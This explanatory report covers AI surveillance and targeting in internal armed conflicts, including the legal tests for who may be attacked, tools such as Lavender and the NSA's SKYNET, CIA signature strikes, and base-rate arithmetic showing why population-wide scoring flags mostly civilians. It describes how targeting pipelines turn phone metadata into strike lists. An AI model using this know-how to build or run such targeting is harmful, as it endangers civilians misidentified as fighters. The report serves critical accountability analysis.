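# AI surveillance and targeting in internal armed conflicts, and who answers for the harm

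## What are internal armed conflicts, and what does accountability mean in them?

An internal armed conflict is sustained fighting between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Governments fighting these conflicts increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch the population, score people as suspects and choose whom to arrest or strike. In Myanmar, the military regime that seized power in February 2021 both monitors the population and carries out strikes. On 2 May 2025, a policeman at a checkpoint near the city of Mawlamyine typed bus passengers' identity details into a tablet that could check them against a national database of wanted people, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025). Campaign groups say the system uses AI and facial recognition, though sources told Frontier Myanmar that officials were only checking details by hand. In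 areas its opponents hold, the military uses air strikes. Its air strikes killed at least 982 civilians in 2025, including 287 children, according to the UN count in UN Geneva's *Myanmar at a ‘crossroads’* (2026). The conflict monitor ACLED found in *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026) that arrests occur mostly in the cities the military controls tightly, and bombing mostly in the regions it is trying to retake.

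Whether a government must try to arrest a person it has found or may kill them without warning depends first on whether the violence counts as an armed conflict.

### Where unrest ends and armed conflict begins

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, the core treaties of the law of war (also called international humanitarian law), use the term "armed conflict" without defining it. The working definition of an internal armed conflict, or "non-international armed conflict" in legal language, comes from *The Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1995). In that case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that such a conflict exists when there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups within one country. Later judges drew two tests from that definition. The armed group must be organised, and the fighting must be intense enough.

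The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have entrusted with promoting the law of war, explains how it applies the tests of organisation and intensity in *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024). Signs of organisation include a command structure with disciplinary rules, control of territory, a supply of weapons and recruits, and the ability to negotiate a ceasefire as a single party. Signs of intensity include the number and length of clashes, the weapons used, the number of people killed or displaced, and the extent of the destruction. No single sign is essential. The conflict in Myanmar easily meets both tests. Resistance groups control large parts of the country, the fighting has displaced more than 3.6 million people, and UN Geneva reports 1,140 air strikes on civilian targets in 2025, compared with nine in 2021.

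Most cases are less clear, because outsiders rarely know how a clandestine group runs itself. In these cases, the ICRC allows evidence of intensity to help establish organisation, though not to replace it as a requirement. The reasoning is that a group that has fought many long engagements probably has commanders and a way of getting weapons.

A riot can be very bloody and still not be an armed conflict, because a crowd has no command. A single bombing by a well-run group is almost certainly not one either. The ICRC sets no minimum duration but thinks it "extremely unlikely" that one use of force would be intense enough. Below the threshold, police, intelligence or military action against unrest or suspected militants is an internal security operation, and the rules of policing apply. According to *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009),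 which the ICRC published as its own reading of the law, it makes no difference whether officials call their opponents rioters, terrorists or gangsters.

Nobody has the job of deciding whether violence in a country amounts to an armed conflict. The parties judge for themselves, and the ICRC reaches its own view, which it usually shares with them and with the public. The legal classification depends on the facts, regardless of whether anyone declares or denies a war. Governments still argue over the label because it has political and practical value.

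Some governments deny that a conflict exists because they regard the other side as illegitimate. Admitting one would mean conceding that people whom ministers call bandits have something like an army, and that the police have lost control of part of the country. It would also strengthen the ICRC's grounds for offering its services there. But applying the law of war to a group does not change its legal status, so admitting a conflict would not legitimize the group in law. Governments can also be tempted to overstate a conflict, because soldiers in an armed conflict may attack enemy fighters for being fighters, while police may not kill on that basis. A government that describes a wave of bombings or a crime problem as a war can therefore claim a power to kill suspects whom it would otherwise have to arrest.

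A government's allies can also come under the law of war. In the ICRC's view, a foreign state becomes a party to an existing conflict if it contributes directly to the government's fighting, for instance by helping to plan and coordinate operations, but not if it only helps the government build up its forces. When a country passes surveillance data to a partner fighting insurgents, the more closely the data are tied to a particular attack, the harder it is for that country to claim that it is outside the conflict.

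Lawyers disagree about how to classify the fighting in Gaza. Israel's High Court of Justice held in 2006 that the law of international conflict governed attacks on Palestinian armed groups, which operated under an occupation. Melzer accepts that such groups can be party to a separate non-international conflict. The basic rules on attack apply either way.

### Whom an army may attack

Those rules bind armed groups as well as states, in both internal and international wars, as the ICRC (2020) has restated. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell fighters from civilians and aim only at fighters and military objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack even a proper target if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Under the rule of precautions, commanders must do everything feasible before and during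 an attack to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and stop if it becomes clear that they were wrong.

A mistake about distinction leads to mistakes about the other two. When attackers weigh civilian harm, they need not count people who are taking a direct part in the fighting. So if an analyst wrongly lists a shopkeeper as a fighter, the shopkeeper becomes a target and is left out of the count of expected civilian deaths. A commander who then weighs proportionality carefully may still get it wrong.

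"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, which gives commanders some discretion. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that this discretion should be limited. In its view, an army that adopts an AI system that leaves its officers minutes to check a target has created the time pressure itself and cannot use it as an excuse. This is an advocacy group's interpretation, and the briefing cites no court ruling to support it. But it is hard to see how the rule could work without this limit, because any army could escape the duty to check by buying faster software.

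Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties don't define that phrase either, so the ICRC offers a test for specific acts, which Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* summarises. The act must be likely to damage the other side's military operations or capacity, or to kill protected people or destroy protected property. It must cause the harm directly, in one step, or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. Melzer adds that the act must be linked to the conflict, which in practice means helping one party against another. A villager who sells rice to insurgents does not meet the test, but one who plants a roadside bomb for them does, and may lawfully be attacked while doing so.

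People whose regular role in an organised armed group is to fight have what Melzer calls a "continuous combat function". They are no longer civilians, and soldiers may attack them at any time, even when they are asleep, until they leave that role. The rule is partly meant to be fair to both sides. If insurgents recovered their protection every evening, they could strike soldiers at will and be safe at home, and the armies fighting them would soon stop respecting the law. The category includes recruits whom the group has trained and equipped to fight, even before their first attack. But it is narrow. Financiers, recruiters and propagandists remain civilians, however much the group depends on them, and so do people who smuggle weapons outside a specific operation. The state may prosecute all of them for that work but may not attack them for it.

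In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian. Melzer concedes that overcoming this presumption cannot require proof to the standard of a criminal court. He says that how sure a commander must be depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would cause, but he sets no numerical threshold. The lack of a threshold becomes awkward when software gives each suspect a score.

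The guidance is influential but not binding, and not all states accept it. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) compares it with the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, in which the American military takes a different approach to direct participation. The disagreement matters because an army that defines fighters more broadly may, under its own reading of the law, lawfully put more people on its target list.

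Human rights law allows police to kill only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life and less extreme means will not do. If the commander of an armed group is asleep at home during an armed conflict, the army may bomb the house, subject to proportionality and precautions. In an internal security operation, the police have to go and arrest him, and they may shoot only if he, or someone with him, threatens a life at that moment. His rank, which counts for a great deal in an armed conflict, gives the police a reason to arrest him but not to kill him.

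Human rights law still applies in war. States may not derogate from the right to life, meaning they may not formally suspend it in an emergency, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* makes clear that this holds in armed conflict too. How human rights law fits with the law of war is contested on a question that matters for counterinsurgency, a government's effort to defeat an armed group that depends on a civilian population. The question is whether soldiers must capture a fighter when they can do so without added risk to themselves. Some of the experts whom the ICRC consulted held that they must, and others insisted that the law of war contains no such duty. Melzer argues that restraint should grow with control, so that the more a raid on one selected person resembles peacetime policing, the less force necessity will justify. Soldiers in these wars often do both combat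 and policing, and the ICRC has noted that states increasingly expect them to.

### Why armies turn to data

All of this assumes that soldiers can tell fighters from civilians. Insurgents seldom wear uniforms or carry membership cards, and they live among the people they recruit from. Some joined by choice, some under compulsion and some through clan or family ties, and a person may help the group one month and avoid it the next. Melzer describes counterinsurgency forces that constantly meet people with "a more or less hostile attitude" and have to distinguish full-time fighters from occasional ones, and both from civilians who merely sympathise. Soldiers who get this wrong may kill civilians or be killed themselves.

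Without better information, soldiers and police rely on crude signs. The driver's assistant on a bus stopped at the Mawlamyine checkpoint told a passenger that the policeman had no time to check everyone, so he picked young men and women from regions where the resistance is strong. Age and home region are very poor evidence of what any individual has done.

The argument for data is serious and has some support in the law itself. The legal question about a suspected fighter is what role he plays over time. A patrol that sees a man for ten seconds cannot answer it, but months of records of where he went, whom he met and what happened nearby might. The ICRC's experts made a similar distinction. They said that troops responding to an attack usually know little about the people in front of them and should target only those who are fighting, while an operation based on solid intelligence about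 a person's function may strike even when that person is doing nothing hostile. Good information therefore makes errors less likely and also widens what an army may lawfully do.

Militaries use AI because there are far too many records for analysts to read. Human Rights Watch, a critic of these systems, accepts that militaries value them for processing sensor data and producing target nominations (proposals, not yet approved, to attack a particular person or place) faster and on a larger scale than staff can.

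Melzer warns that membership of an armed group must not rest on "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error". Yet the data states hold most of, such as phone logs, contact lists and household registers, largely records affiliation and family ties. Phone logs can show that a man often calls a fighter, but not whether he is a fighter himself, the fighter's brother, or the person who sells the fighter phone credit.

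### Explanation, questioning, consequences

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone with the power to question it and impose consequences. If an air strike kills six people in a farmhouse and their neighbours insist that all six were farmers, the commander must explain what the army believed about those people, what evidence it had, and who approved the attack. Someone outside the chain of command, perhaps a judge or a parliamentary inquiry, can demand the file and reject the explanation. The consequences might be a prosecution, a dismissal, payment to the families, or an order to change the procedure.

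Explanation has eroded when the commander can honestly report only that the software ranked the farmhouse highly. Human Rights Watch distinguishes several causes. A model may give no readable reasons for its output, or nobody may know what data went into it. The problem may come from how sensors, classifiers and screens interact. Officials may classify the file, or operators may never have written anything down. Secrecy and bad record-keeping are much older than machine learning, and a government could fix both by order, but a model that gives no reasons is harder to fix.

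People responsible for harm can escape questioning even when every court stays open. Kayuni (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and war crimes in Africa*, writes that emergency powers and military-led operations limit what judges may examine, that governments buy surveillance systems from foreign vendors through opaque contracts, and that many domestic courts lack the technical skill to assess digital evidence. The article is a short overview by a Malawian government lawyer and does not count cases, so it is better evidence that these weaknesses exist than of how common they are.

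AI could make consequences harder to impose because everyone involved can blame someone else. Kayuni notes that AI systems spread a decision across politicians, commanders, operators and private suppliers. He also says that international criminal law has no category of algorithmic responsibility, and that a system's complexity is no defence for a person who knew the risk that crimes would follow. Any erosion of accountability here would therefore come less from changes in the law than from prosecutors not bringing cases.

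The word also presupposes that some accountability existed before. Kayuni reports limited judicial scrutiny and rare prosecutions across African conflicts, and these would exist without any software. A fair test therefore has to compare how the same state handled its mistakes before and after it adopted these tools. That comparison may show little change in Myanmar, where investigators at the Myanmar Mechanism (2026), a UN body that gathers evidence of crimes there, found a pattern of deliberate air attacks on civilians. More accurate data would not have spared people whom the military meant to hit. The harder cases for accountability are states whose judges and legislators could make the army answer for its actions before it adopted the software.

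## How does AI turn surveillance data into suspects and targets?

Surveillance data leads to a strike or an arrest through a sequence of steps. Agencies collect records, and clerks or software link them to individuals. Programs analyse the records, and some give each person a score. An officer decides how high a score must be to count as grounds for suspicion. Staff nominate targets, someone with authority approves them, and troops or police carry out the strike or arrest. Afterwards somebody may check whether the army was right about the person. AI is used mainly for analysis and scoring, and a mistake in an early step carries through the later ones unless a person catches it.

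### From records to a person

For every call and text, phone companies log which number contacted which, when, and through which mast. Intelligence agencies call these logs metadata because they leave out what people said. A state that controls or can tap the network gets almost everyone's metadata. Human Rights Watch (2024) recounts that in October 2023 Israeli officers showed journalists a live map that divided Gaza into 620 sections and reportedly tracked more than a million phones. Before the war, Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions. Armies combine metadata with intercepted conversations, drone video, street cameras, informers' reports and identity databases like the one the policeman near Mawlamyine consulted.

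The volume of surveillance data grows much faster than the number of analysts. Early Predator drones filmed a patch of ground about 100 metres across, according to Atwood's *Activity-Based Intelligence* (2015), an article in a US military journal. The wide-area cameras the Pentagon was then planning would cover a square 30 kilometres on each side, 90,000 times the area.

A call log identifies a SIM card and a handset, and a camera records a face or a number plate. A person or a program has to decide that the SIM, the face and an entry in a household register all belong to the same man. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer by the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, describes how a fictional man is targeted with technology that Airwars says advanced militaries already use. In the story, the software takes his name from the phone company's registration data, and analysts then attribute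 all of that phone's activity to him.

Linking a phone to a person often fails in a war. People lose phones, borrow them and change numbers when the network goes down. Mast data also give only a rough location. Human Rights Watch concludes that phone data cannot establish that a specific person is in a specific place at a specific time. A wrong link is hard to spot later because the later steps treat it as correct. If a son carries his father's phone, for example, an otherwise flawless analysis of the father's movements may describe the son's instead.

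### What each kind of analysis can show

Engineers train object detection programs on labelled images to mark trucks, people or weapons in drone video and satellite photographs, and to follow them as they move. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, uses computer vision, according to Airwars. An analyst can learn from such software that four people loaded boxes onto a truck, but not what was in the boxes or whose side the people were on. In the Airwars story, the software labels such figures "military-aged males" from their size and gait, and the analyst concludes that the boxes hold weapons. The label sounds like intelligence about the men's role, but it describes only their bodies. Poor light and unfamiliar surroundings make even that description less reliable.

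Matching programs compare a face or number plate with a stored list and return the most likely entry. The Lieber Institute at West Point points out that face recognition can only identify someone or verify an identity. Whether a match means the person is a fighter depends on how the name got onto the list. False matches are more likely when the person is moving, badly lit or at an awkward angle, as is common in Gaza. A plate match identifies a car but not its driver.

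Link analysis maps a network from calls, messages, meetings and shared journeys. It can lead investigators to people and places they didn't know about, which makes it useful against clandestine groups. The Intercept (2015), an American news site, reported that the CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by following an al-Qaeda courier's calling patterns. But a link doesn't show why two people are in contact, so a man who sells a fighter phone credit appears in the network too. The network also grows quickly with each step. If every phone had 100 regular contacts with no overlap, two steps out from one suspect would reach 10,000 people.

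Classifiers score people by their likeness to known militants. A spam filter learns from millions of messages that users have sorted into spam and not spam, but an army has only a small number of confirmed militants and no list of confirmed civilians, because intelligence services do not investigate people to record that they are harmless. The rest of the population is unlabelled and consists of many civilians and a few undiscovered fighters. In a technique called positive-unlabelled learning, programmers treat the unlabelled people as civilians, at least provisionally, and have the algorithm look for what distinguishes the known militants.

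In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence division, described an AI tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the military first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes it is either Lavender, a system that scores Gaza's residents, or something built on the same technology. Nobody outside the military knows exactly which data raise a score. A 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, describes a very similar machine. The signals it mentions include sharing a chat group with a suspect and repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though most people in a territory under bombardment change address.

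A score from such a system measures resemblance to people the agency already knows about, so militants who behave differently will score low and civilians who live like them will score high. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups, and warns that if the training labels followed similarly broad definitions, the software would flag more people of that sort. Even perfect labels would not settle who may lawfully be attacked, because a financier and a gunman in the same group may have nearly identical phone records, and the law allows an army to attack only the gunman.

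Human Rights Watch calls the technique largely "unsubstantiated guesswork". This criticism is fair if officers treat the score as proof, but less fair if they treat it as a lead. A list on which nine names in ten are wrong can still save a detective time, provided that a real investigation follows and nobody suffers for being on the list in the meantime.

### Pattern-of-life analysis, from one suspect to everyone

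Pattern-of-life analysis means inferring who people are or what they do from records of their movements, contacts and routines. It began as slow work on one suspect at a time. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008) describes how American special forces practised it in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2004 and 2007. An informer, a prisoner or an intercepted call led them to a house or person, which drones then watched around the clock. Soldiers called this the "Unblinking Eye". Meanwhile, analysts noted every place the target visited and everyone he met. The search for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda in Iraq, took more than 600 hours of surveillance before the air strike that killed him.

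The method relied on several sources because each had a gap. Intercepts could locate a phone without revealing who held it. Video could follow a man without identifying him, and informers might know what he intended but not where he was. After enough hours of watching, analysts recognised a target by his walk, companions and the way he parked. Flynn and colleagues recommended keeping three aircraft on a single set of targets day and night, even if other units had none. Drone cameras had too narrow a view to search a wide area, so analysts could not begin until somebody gave them a reason to look at a particular place.

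Watching a suspect for hundreds of hours limited how many people an army could examine, but it also gave the watchers time to notice that the suspect was a civilian, such as a baker. Flynn and colleagues described their own side's successes, so their article does not measure how often such surveillance led to the wrong man. It does show what a pattern of life consisted of when people built it by hand.

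Atwood argued for working in the opposite direction. In his "activity-based intelligence", agencies stamp every record with a place and time as they collect it, and combine the records before anyone studies them. Analysts then search the whole store for patterns, including answers to questions that nobody had asked. He argued that analysts were overwhelmed, and that insurgents in Afghanistan had surprised American and allied units with larger forces even where surveillance aircraft were always overhead. He also cited the Syrian chemical attack of August 2013, saying that American agencies had collected signs of preparations in the three days before it but apparently did not put them together in time. He used the case as a hypothetical exercise, so it illustrates the method's purpose but does not test the method.

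The special forces used pattern-of-life analysis to study the routines of people they already suspected. Software can apply it to a whole population and flag people as suspects based on their routines. An overnight trip that is significant when a known bomb-maker takes it means very little when the traveller is one of several thousand people who took it that week.

Supporters argue that AI can make targeting faster and more careful. Al Nahyan (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) enhanced systems to augment High-Value Target (HVT) location*, argued that insurgent leaders often move on before human analysts finish, that tired analysts fall back on snap judgements, and that machines could identify both the target and nearby civilians. Al Nahyan, an Emirati major, wrote this as a student paper at the US Marine Corps University, and it contains no trial of any such system.

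### Signature strikes

Officers attacked people for fitting a profile before they had machine learning to draw one. The CIA divided its drone attacks in Pakistan into "personality strikes" on a specific person on a kill list and "signature strikes" on groups of suspected militants (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. put new restrictions on CIA drone strikes in Pakistan*, 2011). Signature strikes began in early 2008 under President Bush (Council on Foreign Relations, *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*). President Obama kept the authority, which let the agency rely on "pattern of life" analysis of people whose names it did not know (Cloud, *Rules expand CIA drone use*).

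The US government did not publish its signatures. *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen*, from ProPublica, collected examples that officials had given reporters, mostly anonymously. These ranged widely, from unknown people assembling a car bomb in a compound, who would be lawful targets for almost any army in an armed conflict, to armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border, and people "consorting with known militants". Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was a male aged between 20 and 40. Officials said they applied stricter rules in Yemen and usually required signs of a plot against Americans.

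Officials defended the strikes by saying they followed days of surveillance, and one told the Los Angeles Times in 2010 that the targets' actions over time had made the threat obvious. The CIA's own records suggest less certainty. By May 2010 the United States had acknowledged killing more than 500 people since 2008. IRE's *CIA drones target unnamed suspects in Pakistan* (2010) reports Cloud's finding that the agency had no name, or only fragmentary information, for the vast majority of them. NBC News later reviewed classified reports on strikes between September 2010 and October 2011. According to Reason's *Reports*, the CIA had labelled about one in four of the dead "other militants" because it could not determine their affiliation.

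The CIA's signatures and a classifier both treat certain behaviours as signs of membership in an armed group, and in both cases someone decides how close a match is enough. Officers working by eye can state their rule, so a lawyer can object that jumping into a pickup truck proves nothing, but a model that combines dozens of measurements has no such simple rule to challenge. Engineers can, however, test a model on cases it has not seen, while nobody has published an error rate for the CIA's signatures.

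Governments still kill unidentified people in this way. US forces have attacked small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific since September 2025. By late July 2026, officials had posted videos showing the deaths of 221 people, according to WOLA (2026), a human rights group in Washington. WOLA's *Killing Spree* notes that Pentagon officials reportedly do not know who many of the dead were, but regard them all as at least "affiliates" of terrorist organisations.

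### SKYNET

The best public record of a state scoring a whole population's phones is a set of slides that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In the NSA's June 2012 *SKYNET* presentation, analysts asked whether they could use the phones of a few known al-Qaeda couriers to find other people who "behave similarly". They scanned about 55 million phone identities, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

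The call records came from Pakistan's major phone companies, according to a companion presentation in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), which does not explain how the agency obtained them. Working from a rough courier route, analysts searched for phones that had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back within a month. They also looked for frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that only received calls, frequent switching off, overnight trips, visits to airports and pairs of phones that travelled together. A phone was more suspicious if it was one or two contacts away from a known suspect. The courier model itself used 80 measurements of how people moved and used their phones, and did not follow chains of calls from suspects.

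To test the model, the NSA used seven phone identities belonging to known couriers. Analysts trained it on six, checked whether it could pick out the seventh from among 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, and repeated this with each of the seven left out in turn. They assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people. They then set the threshold so that the model found half the couriers and counted how many other phones it flagged.

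The simplest model measured how closely each phone's behaviour matched that of the average courier. A random forest, which performed better, combined the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts phones using a series of questions about their behaviour. The analysts also checked how many of the highest-scoring phones, out of 55 million, the NSA was already monitoring, or had "tasked" in its jargon.

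| Method | Other phones flagged when half the couriers are found | Already monitored, top 500 | Already monitored, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with phones from intelligence reports added | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The model placed six monitored phones in its top 100, about 46 times as many as a random draw would produce, and the analysts concluded that they were "on the right track". But the error rates rest on only seven known couriers, so missing half means finding three or four. The false-alarm rate fell from 0.18% to 0.008% after the analysts added phones that appeared in intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and had "interesting" travel patterns. Nobody had confirmed that these phones belonged to couriers,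 and choosing them by their travel trained the model on what analysts already found suspicious. The extra data also made the model slightly worse at ranking the known couriers near the top. Even at 0.008%, it would wrongly flag about 4,400 of the 55 million phones.

Being monitored is also poor evidence that someone is a militant. The Intercept reported that the visible part of the high-scorer list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service. The slides record only that many of the other 479 phones in the top 500 had interesting travel patterns, not what any later investigation found.

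A slide in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) shows that the highest-scoring phone that travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and adds that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied membership. He had interviewed bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, which took him to the places their couriers went. The model seems to have worked as its designers intended, since he did behave like a courier. It is not clear that the model made him a suspect, because he already had a number on a US watch list, and the NSA declined to explain why.

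Nobody has shown publicly that a SKYNET score led to a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says such analysis was more likely one source among several, and the companion slides call for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not speaking of this program. The Just Security article also warns that analysts who work mainly from people's associations may gradually come to treat those associations as participation in the fighting.

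### From a score to a strike or an arrest

In Gaza, according to reports that Human Rights Watch cites, Israeli officers choose the score above which a person can become a target. The data doesn't dictate that choice. Lowering the cutoff lengthens the list without any new intelligence, and the people added are those the model ranks as less likely suspects. Pressure for more targets can therefore change who counts as a suspect.

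Target nomination turns a name on the list into a proposal for action, and accounts of the same tool differ. The Israeli military describes its system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that statement and the view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that such tools are only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. If so, the outcome depends heavily on the checks that follow. An analyst can check a nomination by going back to the original intercept and questioning an informer. In the Airwars story, the analyst has three minutes, looks at some of the evidence the software has chosen, skips the rest and confirms the score. Those conditions make it much harder to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking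 it properly.

A strike needs a current location, which a phone can provide. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military has a tool that alerts operators when the phone of someone marked as a target enters a chosen place, reportedly often the family home. Because the alert follows the phone, a strike can kill whoever has it if the phone was linked to the wrong person earlier in the process. An arrest leaves more room for correction, since a prisoner can say he is the wrong man. Flynn and colleagues wrote that special forces normally preferred to capture insurgents because prisoners could talk.

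An army can learn how often its targeting is wrong by reviewing strikes afterwards. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, lists a lack of such reviews among the concerns about Israel's targeting tools. Skewed reviews can be as bad as none. In a New York Times passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Obama administration officials said the government in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after death. Under that rule, killing an unidentified man of military age counts as a success, and if his records are added to the training data, the next model will learn to flag similar men.

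Outsiders can seldom tell which step failed unless a review is published. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), a missile strike on 28 February 2026 hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard base, and Iran says at least 168 people died. Critics quickly blamed AI, but former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error, as reported in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

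### What platforms and language models add

Analysts once had to ask one office for phone records and another for video. A fused platform puts both on a single map, keyed to place and time, much as Atwood proposed, and often handles target nomination and approval as well. This can improve a decision, because an officer who sees a high score can immediately check whether the video supports it. It can also make weak evidence look strong. If one wrongly registered SIM produces a suspicious journey, a suspicious contact and an alert at a suspicious house, the officer sees what look like three independent signs, all from the same mistake.

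Since 2024 armies have been adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models can process ordinary language, the material that older software handled worst. SKYNET's analysts found extra training examples by searching reports for one keyword. A language model can read the reports, translate intercepts, summarise a file and sort social media posts by which side they appear to support. More of what people write and say can therefore be used to score them.

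A language model's errors also differ from a classifier's. A classifier produces a number, which at least looks like an estimate, while a language model produces fluent sentences in which a mistranslated idiom reads as smoothly as a correct one. In Airwars's story, software mistranslates a text message as "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is away, and the phrase starts an emergency procedure that leaves no time to ask anyone else.

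Most of the military uses documented so far involve this kind of reading and summarising. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that the US military has built Anthropic's Claude into its main targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to rewrite intelligence reports in plain language for officers and analysts. A human officer reviews the platform's recommendations and either authorises a strike or passes the file up for further approval. In March 2026 the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered a phase-out of its tools within six months. The company had refused to let the government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

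## Why do these systems mistake civilians for fighters?

These systems mistake civilians for fighters in large part because fighters are rare. Even in a serious insurgency, almost everyone a population-wide system scores is a civilian, so a very low error rate can still put more civilians than fighters on a list. Poor data, evasion by insurgents and hurried review add more errors.

More accurate missiles do not prevent misidentification. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), Dorsey and Moffett note that a strike can technically count as "precise" if it hits its intended target, even if the target was the wrong person. In statistics, precision is the share of people flagged as fighters who are fighters.

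### The arithmetic of rare fighters

When fighters are rare, even a system with a low error rate can flag mostly civilians. In a hypothetical territory, 1,000 of the 1,000,000 adults are fighters. A system scores everyone and flags 80% of the fighters, but also 0.5% of the 999,000 civilians. Its list therefore has 800 fighters and 4,995 civilians, a precision of about 14%, so roughly six in seven people on it are civilians.

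The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times s}{p \times s + (1-p) \times f}$$

where *p* is the share of the population who are fighters, *s* is the share of fighters the system finds, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of civilians it wrongly flags. Precision depends heavily on *p*, which the engineers do not control. The table keeps *s* at 80% and changes the other quantities.

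| Invented case | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fighters among 1,000,000 adults, false-positive rate 0.5% | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| Same territory, false-positive rate 0.05% | 800 | 500 | 62% |
| Only 200 fighters left, false-positive rate 0.5% | 160 | 4,999 | 3% |
| 1,000 fighters in one district of 20,000 adults, false-positive rate 0.5% | 800 | 95 | 89% |

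People often assume that a system that wrongly flags one civilian in 200 is wrong about only one in 200 of the people it flags. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. Computer security engineers ran into it when they built software to spot intruders among millions of harmless network events. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) of the US Army Research Laboratory notes that Stefan Axelsson explained the problem in 2000, and complains that there is still no clear understanding of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

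A government that is winning moves toward the case with 200 fighters left. As insurgents die, surrender or go home, the civilians stay where they were, and the same software at the same setting flags as many of them as before. Civilians therefore become a larger share of its list, even though the software works no worse than it did. A commander who remembers that the tool worked well at the height of the war has no reason to notice the change. If headquarters still expects the same number of targets each week, more of those targets will be civilians.

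The trouble with these systems comes from scoring everyone. The best argument for them is the single-district case, where fighters are one adult in 20 and the same mediocre tool gives a list that is mostly right. An army that already has good reason to look at a particular place or network can use software to search it, much as American special forces chose which house to watch based on an informer or an intercepted call.

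Checking names against a second source can also make a weak list more accurate. Suppose the army checks all 5,795 names with informers, who confirm 80% of the real fighters and wrongly confirm 5% of the civilians. That leaves 640 fighters and about 250 civilians, a precision of 72%, but it also drops 160 real fighters from the list. This calculation assumes that the informers' mistakes are independent of the software's. If an informer names a man because soldiers have already been asking about him, or if both reports rely on the same wrongly registered SIM card, the second check adds little or nothing.

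SKYNET, the NSA programme that scored phones in Pakistan, had a far lower false-positive rate than the invented system but a far larger population to search. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that, at the 0.18% rate in some of the agency's tests, the model could mislabel about 99,000 of the 55 million phone users. If, for illustration, 1,000 of those users were couriers and the model found half of them, about 0.5% of the people it flagged would be couriers at that rate, and about 10% at the agency's best rate of 0.008%. Such a list could supply leads, but using it to decide whom to attack would be indefensible.

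### Learning from past suspects

The example so far assumes that somebody knows who the 1,000 fighters are. In practice, the software learns from the army's files, such as arrest records, intelligence reports and watch lists, which include some innocent people. If one name in five on a list of "known militants" is wrong, a model that reproduces the list perfectly will score 100% when engineers test it against that list, even though one in five of the people it flags is not a militant.

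The files also reflect where the police have searched. Two valleys might have equal numbers of fighters, but the police might search one of them four times as often. If every search is equally likely to turn up a fighter, the police will have about four times as many militants on file from that valley as from the other, and a model trained on the files will treat living there as a sign of guilt. Officers will then search that valley even more. Privacy International, a campaign group, raised this problem at a 2026 UN meeting on AI in counter-terrorism, pointing out that the data reflects disproportionate policing of some groups.

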